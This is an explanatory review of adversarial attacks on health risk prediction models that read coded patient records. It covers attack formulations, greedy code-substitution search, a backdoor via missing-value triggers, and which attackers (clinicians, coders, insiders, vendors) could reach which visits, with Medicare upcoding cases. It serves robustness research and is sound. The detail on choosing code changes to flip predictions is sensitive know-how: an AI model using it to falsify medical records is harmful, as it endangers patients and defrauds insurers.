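# Adversarial attacks on health risk prediction from patient records when the attacker can reach few visits and change few codes

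## What does a health risk model read, and what does it mean to attack it?

A health risk model uses a patient's medical record to estimate how likely the patient is to develop a disease or suffer an event, such as heart failure or death in hospital. The record comes from hospital systems or insurance claims, and much of it consists of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the record to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, while leaving the record looking much like the original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack. The attacker changes the record given to the trained model but leaves the model alone. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training.

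The threat from such attacks depends heavily on how much of the record the attacker can change. An attacker who can rewrite forty visits at will has an easier job than one who can reach only a few visits and swap a handful of codes. Comparing the two requires an exact description of the record, the model and the permitted changes.

### The record

Researchers write a patient's record as a sequence of visits, V = [v₁, v₂, …, v_T], where T is the number of visits. The visit at position t is one dated encounter and holds a set of medical codes, v_t = {c₁, c₂, …, c_n}. The visits are ordered in time, but the codes within a visit have no order. In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) contrast this with text, which also consists of discrete symbols but in which word order matters.

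A neural network takes numbers as input, so Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, turn each visit into a vector with one position for every code in the vocabulary. A position holds 1 if the visit contains that code and 0 otherwise. Nearly all positions are 0. In the three insurance datasets of Ye and colleagues, patients average 39 to 41 visits, with between four and five codes per visit, out of about 7,800 to 8,800 distinct codes. *Graph-Enhanced Disease Trajectory Discovery and Temporal Endpoint Forecasting* (2026) still uses this format, describing each hospital admission by a vector of 749 zeros and ones, for up to 24 admissions.

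Most of the attack literature uses diagnosis codes from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The United States used its own version until October 1, 2015, when the more detailed ICD-10-CM replaced it, according to the CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Clinical Modification (ICD–CM)*. ICD-9's chapters mostly follow body systems. Within a chapter, three digits identify a category, and the digits after the point narrow it down. For example, cholera is 001, and the *ICD Title & Code Cross Reference File* lists three codes under it: 001.0 and 001.1 for two types of the bacterium, and 001.9 for cases that leave the type unspecified.

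Neighbouring codes can differ a lot in meaning. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 250.00 and 250.01, the codes for type II and type I diabetes. They share the parent 250.0, but the two diseases have different causes and almost never occur in the same patient. Likewise, 820.8 is a closed fracture of the neck of the femur and 820.9 is an open one.

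"Category" can also mean a wider group than the codes that share their first three digits. Ye and colleagues take their categories from a separate grouping tool, the Clinical Classifications Software. In their case study, 724.2 (low back pain) and 723.8 (a neck syndrome) both fall under spondylosis. The definition matters because an attacker's substitute set, the codes allowed to replace a given code, usually comes from that code's category.

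### From a score to a label

The model is a function F that takes a patient record V and returns a score F(V), usually between 0 and 1, with higher values for higher risk. The label is 1 if F(V) is greater than a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise. With δ at 0.5, a patient at 0.51 is labeled a future case, but a patient at 0.49 is not. Labels are therefore easiest to flip for patients whose scores are near the threshold.

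The literature calls the model under attack the victim model. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes time steps one after another and carries a running summary forward. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one that predicts death in hospital from measurements such as vital signs and laboratory values.
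- RETAIN runs two recurrent networks over the visits, from the latest back to the earliest. One gives each visit a weight, the other weights the features within each visit, and the prediction rests on the weighted sum.
- SAnD has no recurrence. It uses self-attention, which relates each time step directly to earlier ones. Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Attend and Diagnose*, built it for intensive-care measurements, and Ye and colleagues later applied it to codes.
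- HiTANet, from Luo, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *HiTANet*, adds information about time to each visit, weights the visits with a Transformer (a network built on self-attention), and combines those weights with a second set assigned across the whole history.
- Survival models estimate how long a patient has until an event. The four that Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked (CoxCC, DeepSurv, N-MTLR and DeepHit) forecast acute kidney injury and rank patients by urgency. There is no threshold to cross, so the attacker tries to reverse the ranking and to increase the error in the predicted time.

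Some health risk models are much simpler than these networks. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin et al., 2025) compared a pretrained Transformer with models that only count how often each broad group of codes appears, with separate counts for the past year and for everything earlier. The count-based models generally did better across eight prediction tasks. Results from attacks on RETAIN may not apply to them, because swapping one code for another in the same broad group changes neither the count nor the prediction.

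### The attack problem

Take a patient with true outcome y whose record V the model labels correctly. (If the label is already wrong, there is nothing to flip.) The attacker looks for an altered record V′ that satisfies two conditions:

label(V′) ≠ y  and  d(V, V′) ≤ ε.

Here d(V, V′) is the number of changed codes and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest number of codes the attacker may change in one patient's record. If some visits are closed to the attacker, a third condition is that v′_t = v_t for every closed visit t.

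It is sensible to read Ye and colleagues' budget condition as "at most ε" changes, because they call ε the maximum allowed number of attacks and their procedure takes ε steps. They print the condition with a strict "less than" sign, though, which taken literally would allow only four changes when ε is 5.

An attacker can replace one code in a visit with another (substitution), add a code (addition) or remove one (deletion), and each counts as one change. The distance d for a single visit is therefore the larger of the number of codes that disappear and the number that appear. Going from {a, b} to {a, c, d} takes two changes, a substitution and an addition. Counting changed positions in the 0/1 vector would give three, because a substitution switches one code off and another on. A budget of five codes is therefore not equivalent to a budget of five vector positions.

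Ye and colleagues allow only substitution, because addition and deletion can be treated as substitutions involving an empty code. This is formally correct, but an empty code belongs to no disease category, so deletion is impossible when substitutes must come from the same category as the original code. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues search over all three operations.

Image attacks do not transfer directly to patient records. A pixel is a number on a fine scale. The fast gradient sign method, an early image attack, calculates which direction of change in each pixel increases the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. Together, thousands of shifts too small to see change the prediction. A visit, however, either contains a code or does not, so adding 0.02 to the diabetes position of a visit vector produces something that corresponds to no possible record. The smallest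 possible change is one whole code. The gradient can still suggest which codes matter, but it describes the effect of a tiny step, and the attacker has to change the value all the way from 0 to 1.

Laboratory values are more like pixels, in that an attacker can change them slightly. But Sun and colleagues preferred to alter few entries, because spreading changes across a medical record can create illnesses the patient never had, such as hypertension and heart failure in someone with a clean history. Their attack therefore includes a penalty on the total size of the changes, in a form that pushes most individual changes to exactly zero.

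### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters or gradients; NIST describes such attacks as operating with full knowledge of the system. The attack by Sun and colleagues is white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit records to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access is between the two. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* gives the example of an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. LAVA, the attack on coded records introduced in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019), has white-box and grey-box versions, according to Ye and colleagues. Their own method, MedAttacker, is black-box. They argue this is the realistic case because companies train models on private data and offer them as cloud services.

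A query is one submission of a record to the model to read its output. NIST counts both labels and confidence scores as possible answers to a query. An attacker who sees scores can tell that a swap helped if it lowered the risk from 0.57 to 0.53, while one who sees only labels gets a 1 both times and learns much less.

### The limits, and how to count success

The visit cap is the largest number of a patient's visits that the attacker may alter. Five code changes can touch at most five visits, so a cap of 20 visits out of 40 doesn't restrict an attacker who can change only five codes and is free to choose the visits. Such a cap restricts the attack only if something else, such as which clinic's files the attacker can open, determines which visits are available.

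Only the 2021 version of the MedAttacker paper describes a cap on how many visits the attacker can reach. It sets the maximum at 20, about half of an average record. The conference version, *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2022), reports the same results but gives 20 as the maximum number of visits per patient in the test set, which could mean that the records themselves are shorter and the attacker can reach every visit.

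The perturbation budget is easier to state, though not everyone accepts a plain count of changed codes. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues object that codes carry unequal amounts of information, so one change can distort a patient's history more than another. Instead of capping the number of changes, they require a similarity of at least 0.90 between the original and altered records, as measured by a second neural network. Their objection is reasonable, but a reader can check a count by hand, whereas a similarity score is only as reliable as the network that computed it.

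The attack success rate is the share of test patients whose correct prediction the attack flips, but studies calculate this share differently. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, the model labels 800 of them correctly, and the attack flips 200 of those correct predictions. Dividing by all 1,000 patients, as Ye and colleagues do, gives 20%, which equals the drop in the model's accuracy. Dividing by the 800 correct predictions gives 25%, which describes the attack more directly.

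### A worked example

An invented patient has three visits and later develops heart failure. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the model in this example starts from 0.10 and adds a fixed amount for each code, though in a real network the effect of one code depends on the others. The threshold δ is 0.50. The attacker may only substitute codes, and each code has one permitted substitute.

| Visit | Code in the record | Adds | Permitted substitute | Adds |
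|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250.00, type II diabetes | 0.08 | 250.01, type I diabetes | 0.07 |
| 1 | 401.9, hypertension, unspecified | 0.12 | 401.1, benign hypertension | 0.07 |
| 2 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 0.14 | 490, bronchitis, unspecified | 0.04 |
| 2 | 724.2, low back pain | 0.00 | 724.5, backache, unspecified | 0.00 |
| 3 | 786.05, shortness of breath | 0.13 | 786.07, wheezing | 0.09 |
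| 3 | 729.5, pain in limb | 0.00 | 729.1, muscle pain | 0.00 |

The original score is 0.57, so the model correctly assigns label 1. If the attacker can reach all three visits, one substitution is enough to change the label to 0. Replacing 496 with 490 in visit 2 lowers the score by 0.10, to 0.47.

If the attacker can reach only two visits, 1 and 3, the decisive swap in visit 2 is no longer available. The best single change left is replacing 401.9 with 401.1, which brings the score to 0.52. That is still above the threshold, so the attack fails with a budget of one change. With a second change, the attacker can also replace 786.05 with 786.07, and the score drops to 0.48.

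| Open visits | Budget ε | Lowest score within reach | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 (flipped) |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.48 | 0 (flipped) |
| 3 only | 2 | 0.53 | 1 |

In the last row, a larger budget does not help because visit 3 contains only one code worth changing. If the attacker could choose which single visit to change, they would pick visit 2 and succeed with one swap. The outcome also depends on which operations are permitted. If the attacker could delete codes, removing 786.05 from visit 3 would lower the score to 0.44, and the attack would succeed with one visit open and one code changed.

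## Who could alter a patient's record, and how much of it could they reach?

In the worked example, the attacker needed one swap if visit 2 was open and two if it was closed. A visit is usually closed for an ordinary reason, such as another hospital holding the file or the attacker's account not allowing edits. A realistic visit cap therefore depends on who the attacker is. The attacker's aim matters too, because someone who gains from a higher risk score will add codes, while someone who wants a lower one will leave codes out.

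### Motives

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that US health care gives many people a reason to attack medical models. Insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to the codes they submit, so providers gain from codes that pay more and insurers gain from refusing them. A drug company could profit by pushing an algorithm's output toward a good result if a trial used that algorithm to measure patients' response. Their experiments attacked image classifiers, and they extended the argument to billing codes by analogy. But they noted that some providers already "upcode", choosing the diagnoses or procedures that bring the highest payment, and that this is arguably an adversarial attack on a reimbursement algorithm.

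A follow-up article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, gives two examples closer to risk prediction. The first is hypothetical. Insurers had begun to refuse opioid prescriptions because of risk scores, and a doctor convinced that a patient needed the drug might enter codes chosen to get it approved.

The second is real. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to deny a claim for the syndrome. In the illustration that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues give, three codes, for hypertension, high cholesterol and high triglycerides, replace one (277.7, metabolic syndrome). That counts as three changes in a single visit under the distance defined earlier, which is within a budget of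 five. Every code on the new claim can be true, so a reviewer looking for false diagnoses would find none.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, although cruder manipulation was extremely common. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) constructed eight attack scenarios, which they labeled projections rather than documented incidents. The evidence that anyone would attack a deployed risk model is therefore indirect, and the best of it comes from billing.

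### Six possible attackers

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 101 papers on the security and privacy of health care AI. They sort attackers into patients, health care practitioners, companies that run the models, third-party organisations such as insurers, and cybercriminals. For each group, they describe what the attackers know, what they can do (alter training data, alter the records given to a trained model, submit queries), and whether they aim to corrupt outputs, steal information or disrupt the service. Only about 2% of the research surveyed concerned disease risk prediction.

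In this taxonomy, an attacker either controls the test data or doesn't. It doesn't measure how many visits or codes an attacker can reach, and has no separate category for billing coders, whose access differs from a nurse's. The table below divides attackers more finely. Its entries are judgments based on the access each role normally has in the United States.

| Attacker | Visits within reach | Can they remove codes? | Do they see the model's output? | Trace |
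|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Current and future visits, through what they report | Only by withholding information | Rarely | Nothing that looks like tampering |
| Clinician | Visits they conducted | Yes, in their own entries | Often, including the score | Name and time on each edit |
| Billing coder | Every claim their employer files | Yes, from the claim | Usually only whether the insurer paid | Claim and chart disagree |
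| Insider with database access | Every visit one organisation stores | Yes | Depends on the job | Log entry, unless they control the log |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Whatever the account can edit | As the account allows | As the account allows | Log entry under the account holder's name |
| Data vendor | Every visit that passes through its systems | Yes | Yes, if it also runs the model | Mismatch with the source record |

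Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might hide symptoms to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or exaggerate them to move up a surgery waiting list. But a patient can only report being short of breath, and a clinician decides whether to enter 786.05, the code for that symptom. Patients mostly can't change old entries or diagnoses that rest on a scan or a blood test. Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, they can ask for a correction to an old entry, but the provider may refuse if the record is accurate and complete. A provider who agrees must at least mark the affected entry and attach or link the correction to it.

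**Clinicians.** Of the six, a clinician comes closest to the black-box attacker that Ye and colleagues assume. If the model's score appears on the screen, a doctor can change a code, see how the score changes, and try another. They may do this for money or, as in the opioid example, because they believe the model is wrong about the patient. But a doctor can reach few visits. A cardiologist who has seen a patient four times can edit those four visits, but has no ordinary way to edit records from a hospital across town.

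A billing coder can change the insurance claims that an insurer's model uses without changing the patient's medical chart. Ye and colleagues tested their attack on this kind of claims data. A hospital model that uses the chart directly would not be affected. To catch the change, an auditor has to compare the claim with the chart.

**Insiders.** Abtahi and colleagues consider insiders such as records staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who can change data within the scope of their jobs but can't alter the model's code or the system that runs it. A database administrator has wider reach and may be able to edit every visit the organisation holds. HIPAA's security rule requires providers and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, but it doesn't list exactly what a log must contain. Such a log can show who changed a diagnosis and when,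 but someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the diagnosis was false.

An outsider with a stolen password has only that account's permissions, so they could do much more with an administrator's login than with a receptionist's. Chang and colleagues expect criminals mainly to deploy ransomware, disrupt systems or steal data. Changing a stranger's heart failure prediction would earn them little by comparison, unless someone paid them to do it.

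Lack of technical skill does little to stop an attacker. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four security tests, including two attacks that alter patient data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs, for about 67 and 44 cents per run respectively. The agents already had the model file, but an outsider would still have to get access to the model and the records.

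**Vendors.** A company that transfers, cleans or codes records between the clinic and the model could alter any visit. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that five vendors supplied about half of the US market for electronic records and hundreds supplied the rest, with no universally shared way to verify that a message arrived unaltered. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of the data at the moment of capture and comparing it with what the model receives. This would expose a vendor's changes, but not a false code that a clinician entered at the start.

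Insiders and vendors may also be able to alter training data, which would let them plant a backdoor in the model. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, attacked models that predict death in hospital from 17 clinical measurements over 48 hours. Such records have many missing values, and the models receive a 48 × 17 grid of zeros and ones marking which values were measured. The researchers planted records with a particular pattern of missing values, the trigger, in the training data and reversed their labels, so that the trained model would give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appeared. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the simplest model.

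A limit on visits does not protect against the poisoning stage, because the attacker does most of the work before the patient's record exists. The attacker must still add the trigger to that record by replacing its entire missing-value pattern of 816 cells. That is a large number of cells, though the researchers generated patterns that resemble ordinary ones. The method also requires a model that takes the missing-value grid as input. A sequence of diagnosis codes usually has no such grid, since an absent code is recorded as 0, so an attacker would need another trigger.

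### Evidence from Medicare billing

The best evidence on who can reach old visits comes from Medicare Advantage, a US program in which private insurers cover people enrolled in Medicare. The government pays insurers more for sicker patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses a published formula to calculate each patient's risk score from diagnosis codes. The formula predicts costs and ignores the order of visits, so it is much simpler than RETAIN or HiTANet. But it is a deployed risk model, and the organisations that submit the codes gain from a higher score.

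In January 2026, affiliates of the health care group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then pressed doctors to add them to the records of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. CMS requires a face-to-face visit to support each diagnosis, and for outpatient visits the condition must have required or affected the patient's care at that visit. Many of the added diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit. The settlement involved no finding of liability, and Kaiser described the cases as a dispute over billing rules, according to KFF Health News'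 *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*.

If the allegations are accurate, an organisation could reopen any visit in its own files. The additions also left a clear trace, since doctors made them as addenda to the record. The Department of Justice says that Kaiser's compliance office had found the problem in audits and that doctors had complained, yet the practice allegedly continued for about nine years. Robustness tests, in contrast, often assume that an attacker must keep changes small to avoid notice.

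Insurers also review charts, and these reviews add codes far more often than they delete them. Gale (2025) reports in *Chart Reviews Boost Medicare Advantage Payments for 1 in 6 Enrollees* that in 2022, 62% of Medicare Advantage enrollees had at least one chart review, and reviews raised payments for one enrollee in six. Just over 1% of enrollees had a review that removed a condition from their risk score by deleting a diagnosis, according to KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers*. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2019) found that fewer than 1% of chart reviews deleted diagnoses that counted toward payment.

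These figures show who can edit a record and in which direction, but they don't measure fraud, since chart reviews are legal and many of the added diagnoses may be correct. Insurers can also delete codes through these reviews, but doing so lowers the payments they receive. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated in *Questionable Use of Health Risk Assessments Continues to Drive Up Payments* that diagnoses reported only through health risk assessments and related chart reviews led to $7.5 billion in payments. Almost two-thirds of that came from assessments in patients' homes and chart reviews linked to assessments, which insurers or their vendors often carry out instead of the patient's own doctor.

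This fits poorly with an attack that only substitutes codes within a disease category. Addition has the most real-world evidence of any operation, but Ye and colleagues leave it out in practice.

Diagnoses added through "unlinked" chart review records are not associated with a specific visit (CMS, 2026), so a cap on the number of visits an attacker can alter would not restrict one who added codes this way. CMS has decided to exclude these diagnoses from risk scores for 2027, except for people who switch insurers.

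### Where does the limit of 20 visits come from?

Ye and colleagues let the attacker reach at most 20 visits, about half the record, and change at most five codes. Their only justification for these limits is that "there is always physical restriction on the access of EHR [electronic health record] data". They don't say who the attacker would be, and they cite no measurement of access to support either limit.

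The assumption that an attacker can reach only part of a record is reasonable, but it doesn't justify setting the limit at half. Access to electronic records depends mostly on account permissions and on which organisation holds which visits, rather than on the "physical" restrictions that protect paper files. A limit of half the record suits an insider at one of two organisations that share a patient's care equally. It is too high for the cardiologist with four visits and too low for a vendor that handles the whole record.

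The number of visits an attacker can reach also doesn't show which visits they are. Suppose a patient has 40 visits, 22 recorded by a hospital group, 12 by a family doctor and 6 by specialists. An insider at the hospital group can reach 22 visits, the family doctor 12 and the insurer's data vendor all 40. The hospital's 22 might cluster around two serious illnesses, while the family doctor's 12 might be spread over a decade. If a model gives recent visits more weight, each attacker will affect it differently, even if they can all reach the same number of visits.

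Researchers could use data to support a particular cap on the number of visits an attacker can reach. Insurance claims usually identify the provider, so researchers could calculate the largest share of each patient's visits that any one provider holds, and how much that share varies between patients. Edit logs could show how far back staff normally amend records and how many of a patient's old visits one account changes. For billing coders, the insurer's deadline for corrected claims determines how many past visits they can still change.

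Restricted access may explain why an attacker can't change some visits, but it doesn't readily explain the budget of five codes, because a clinician who can edit one code in a visit can usually edit the others. The budget makes more sense as a guess about how many changes a reviewer or a fraud filter would let through. Judging from the Kaiser allegations, that number may be large when the organisation itself wants the changes.

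### Distortion that is already there

*The Ontological Attack Surface*, a July 2026 preprint, proposes starting instead from the measurable ways in which coded data already diverge from patients' actual conditions, which it calls "distortion channels". An attacker could push one of these distortions further rather than invent a new one. In 275 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real patient records, 31.2% of assigned codes were unspecified, meaning that they named a condition without its details.

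The sample has 4,506 rows, or about 16 per admission. If each row is one code, an average admission contains about five unspecified codes, as many as Ye and colleagues allow an attacker to change in a patient's entire record. An unspecified code isn't necessarily wrong, and a reviewer who sees them every day has little reason to question one more. An attacker's change is therefore unlikely to stand out if it replaces a specific code with an unspecified one.

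The preprint also cites a simulation with 1,000 synthetic patients, in which a small, persistent distortion that fed back into the system produced a total error of 2.94. Ordinary drift produced an error of 0.31, and a single large injection produced 0.39. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* has the same figures and adds that coordinated attacks on documentation and coding caused 1.55 times the error of an attack on one of them. These results suggest that an attacker with access to only one visit at a time could still do damage by returning every month. But they depend on distorted outputs influencing later inputs, so they don't show that a one-time change of five codes is harmless to a model that scores a finished record.

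*Adversarial Ontology* (2026) lists six threat categories, including corrupting the classification system and flooding the record with documentation. Its author calls the taxonomy anticipatory and acknowledges that nobody has quantified the economic incentives. Some distortion occurs without an attacker. The same paper reports that AI coding assistants have raised the share of visits billed at higher levels by 8 to 13 percentage points. *The Ontological Attack Surface* recommends monitoring aggregate data for such shifts, which doesn't require access to individual patients' data. This could reveal a vendor that inflates codes across a region, but five altered codes in one record would not noticeably change the totals.

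### Does a robustness test need a realistic attacker?

A model's robustness can arguably be tested without asking who could alter a record. Clinicians and coders make honest mistakes, and a model should withstand them whether or not anyone is attacking it. If a test covers every record that differs from the original by at most ε codes, and none of them flips the label, then no coding mistake of that size can flip it either. This test requires no assumptions about motives, passwords or the layout of a hospital's network.

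The logic is valid if the test includes every plausible mistake, which is doubtful when the budget is small. An average patient in the heart failure dataset of Ye and colleagues has about 164 codes, so five changes are 3% of the record. A clinic that misunderstands one diabetes code could enter it wrongly at every appointment and exceed five changes. Substituting codes within the same disease category also can't reproduce missing diagnoses or codes from another patient's chart.

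Limiting which visits an attacker can change makes an adversarial test even less representative of coding errors. It may be realistic to assume that an attacker can't change half the visits, but honest mistakes occur in all of them. Researchers who set this limit to make the attacker believable can no longer claim that the test also covers coding errors.

The test must also find the most damaging change if one exists. With 20 open visits there are about 85 codes, and Ye and colleagues allow up to ten substitutes for each, so there are up to about three trillion ways to change five codes. No attack tries them all, so when a patient's predicted label doesn't change, the search may have missed a combination that would have changed it. The reported success rate is therefore a minimum for the share of patients whose predictions could be flipped, but a guarantee against errors requires a maximum.

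Even a perfect worst-case test would reveal little about how often mistakes cause harm. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the adversarial noise in their image example has a near-zero probability of occurring by chance. Similarly, in experiments by Ye and colleagues on patient records, random substitutions flipped the predictions for about 1% of test patients, while chosen substitutions flipped 12 to 15%. Random swaps imitate human error only crudely, since real mistakes repeat and cluster. For a better estimate, auditors could recode a sample of charts and record which codes they change. Researchers could then apply the same kinds of changes, at the same rates, to the test records.

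## How few code changes are enough when every visit is open?

Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups tested attacks that could change any part of a record. In the most thorough test, changing one code was enough to flip the prediction for almost every patient. The attacker could add or remove any of 4,130 diagnosis codes in any of 200 visits, which gives 826,000 possible single changes. Ye and colleagues' limits leave about 850 (up to ten substitutes for each of about 85 codes).

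### From laboratory values to codes

In the work of Sun and colleagues, a record is a grid of 19 measurements (6 vital signs and 13 laboratory values) over 48 hours. That makes 912 numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The attacker looks for an altered grid X̃ that minimises

max{Z_old(X̃) − Z_new(X̃), 0} + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁.

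Z_old is the model's raw score for its original label, and Z_new is its score for the label the attacker wants. The first term reaches zero once Z_new rises to Z_old. The second term is the penalty on the total size of the changes, weighted by λ.

The search repeatedly shifts the values slightly to make the wanted label more likely, undoes any change smaller than λ, and checks whether the label has flipped. A larger λ leaves fewer values changed, but those values have to change more. The researchers tried several values of λ and kept, for each patient, the altered record with the best balance between the number of changes and their size.

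Changing 3% of the grid, or about 27 values, by at most 0.15 each flipped the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients. If the heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140, a shift of 0.15 would be 15 beats per minute. Flipping a predicted death to survival was harder. Changing 3% of the grid isn't comparable to changing 3% of the codes in a coded record, because the second percentage leaves out the thousands of codes that the patient doesn't have but an attacker could add.

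The changes clustered in the most recent hours, although the model was also sensitive to earlier values of sodium, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. An attacker who could reach only old entries would probably have done worse. Sun and colleagues wanted to show clinicians which measurements need the most care, not to model such an attacker, and they placed no strict limits on the attack.

LAVA, the attack from *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, extended the idea to coded records. It chooses which codes to change by combining the model's attention weights with a saliency map, which shows how strongly the model's output responds to each code. It is designed to change few codes and avoid changes a reviewer would notice. Against models that use attention, LAVA cut the AUPR from 0.5 to 0.08.

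AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Lowering the risk threshold for flagging a patient raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of patients with the disease for a random one.

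Suppose two of four patients become ill, and the model's ranking from highest to lowest risk is ill, well, ill, well. Precision is 1 at the first ill patient and 2/3 at the second. Their average, 0.83, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. If an attack pushes both ill patients to the bottom of the ranking, the two values become 1/3 and 1/2, and the average drops to 0.42.

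A fall from 0.5 to 0.08 is severe, but it can't be converted into a success rate. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, mistakenly describe it as a drop in accuracy from 50% to 8%. Their own experiments with LAVA are easier to interpret. They attacked two RETAIN models. Accuracy fell from 81% to 43% for the model predicting death in MIMIC-III, and from 73% to 44% for the model predicting hypertension in a Chinese dataset with 62 features per patient. If the attack corrected no wrong predictions, it flipped 47% of the first model's correct predictions and 40% of the second's.

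Ye and colleagues later used LAVA as the white-box comparison for their black-box attack, which did better on their dementia data. Another attack, TSAttack, from *Susceptible temporal patterns discovery for electronic health records* (2021), uses the temporal structure of MIMIC-III records to choose its changes. The altered records help to identify patterns that clinicians should monitor, a purpose similar to that of Sun and colleagues.

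### Searching one change at a time

None of these results gives the smallest number of code changes that would flip a patient's prediction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, came closer to measuring it. They trained an LSTM to predict heart failure from the records of 7,314 patients, each with 4 to 200 visits. The model was 93% accurate. They set aside 500 records to attack and let the attacker switch any code on or off in any visit.

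They describe the attack as a choice of a set S of possible changes, with at most K members:

maximise g(S) subject to |S| ≤ K, where g(S) = max F_wrong(V_l) over all l ⊆ S.

K is the perturbation budget, written as ε until now. V_l is the record after the attacker makes the changes in l, and F_wrong is the score the model gives to the wrong label. S is a set of changes available to the attacker, who need not make all of them. Adding a change to S can never lower g(S), because the attacker can always leave it out.

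Trying every possible set is hopeless. With 826,000 possible changes there are already about 341 billion pairs. Forward stepwise greedy search, or FSGS, builds the set one change at a time instead:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Take each change not yet in the set, and score the record with that change added. If the set already has members, try the new change with every combination of them.
3. Add the change that raises the wrong label's score the most.
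4. Stop if the label has flipped or the set has reached its limit. Otherwise, return to step 2.

FSGS needs only the model's scores, so it is a black-box attack, but its first round requires up to 826,000 model evaluations. Each later round takes about twice as many as the one before, because every new member doubles the number of combinations to try. Six full rounds would take more than 50 million evaluations for one patient.

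Wang and colleagues let FSGS run for up to an hour per record. It flipped the model's prediction for essentially all 500 patients, with an average of 1.00 code changes per patient. When they required the model to give the wrong label a score of at least 0.7 instead of 0.5, one change was still enough.

A complete first round of FSGS tries every possible single change, so if one change can flip the label, FSGS will find it. The greedy search is approximate only from the second change onward, because it then builds on its first choice without testing whether a different one would have worked better.

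### How close greedy search comes to the best attack

Greedy search can go wrong when codes have more effect together than apart. For instance, shortness of breath and swollen legs suggest heart failure more strongly together than either does alone. In the invented example below, B and C are two such codes, and A's effect doesn't depend on the others.

| Codes added | Rise in the wrong label's score |
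|---|---|
| A | 0.06 |
| B | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.08 |
| A and C | 0.08 |
| B and C | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.26 |

With a budget of two changes, greedy search takes A first because it has the largest effect on its own. It then adds B or C, which raises the score by 0.08 in total. The best pair, B and C, would raise it by 0.20.

A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a change adds less (or at least no more) when the attacker has already made others. The example breaks this rule, since C adds 0.02 alone but 0.18 once B is present. The submodularity ratio γ measures how badly a function breaks it:

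γ = min { Σ_{a∈A} [g(S ∪ {a}) − g(S)] / [g(S ∪ A) − g(S)] }.

The minimum runs over all starting sets S and all groups A of further changes. The numerator is the sum of the gains from making each change in the group alone, and the denominator is the gain from making them all together. For B and C, the ratio is (0.02 + 0.02) / 0.20 = 0.2, the lowest in the example. If the ratio is 1 or more for every group, the function is submodular.

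Wang and colleagues use a known theorem that guarantees greedy search at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain for the same budget. This share is 63% at γ = 1, 39% at γ = 0.5 and 18% at γ = 0.2. In the example, greedy search exceeds its guarantee, gaining 0.08 out of a possible 0.20, or 40%.

This guarantee about the score does not ensure that the label flips. Suppose the best five changes would raise a score from 0.10 to 0.60. Even with γ = 1, the theorem only ensures that greedy search achieves at least 63% of that 0.50 increase, which would bring the score to 0.42. At that score the label would stay the same, even though a successful attack exists.

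### The gradient shortcut

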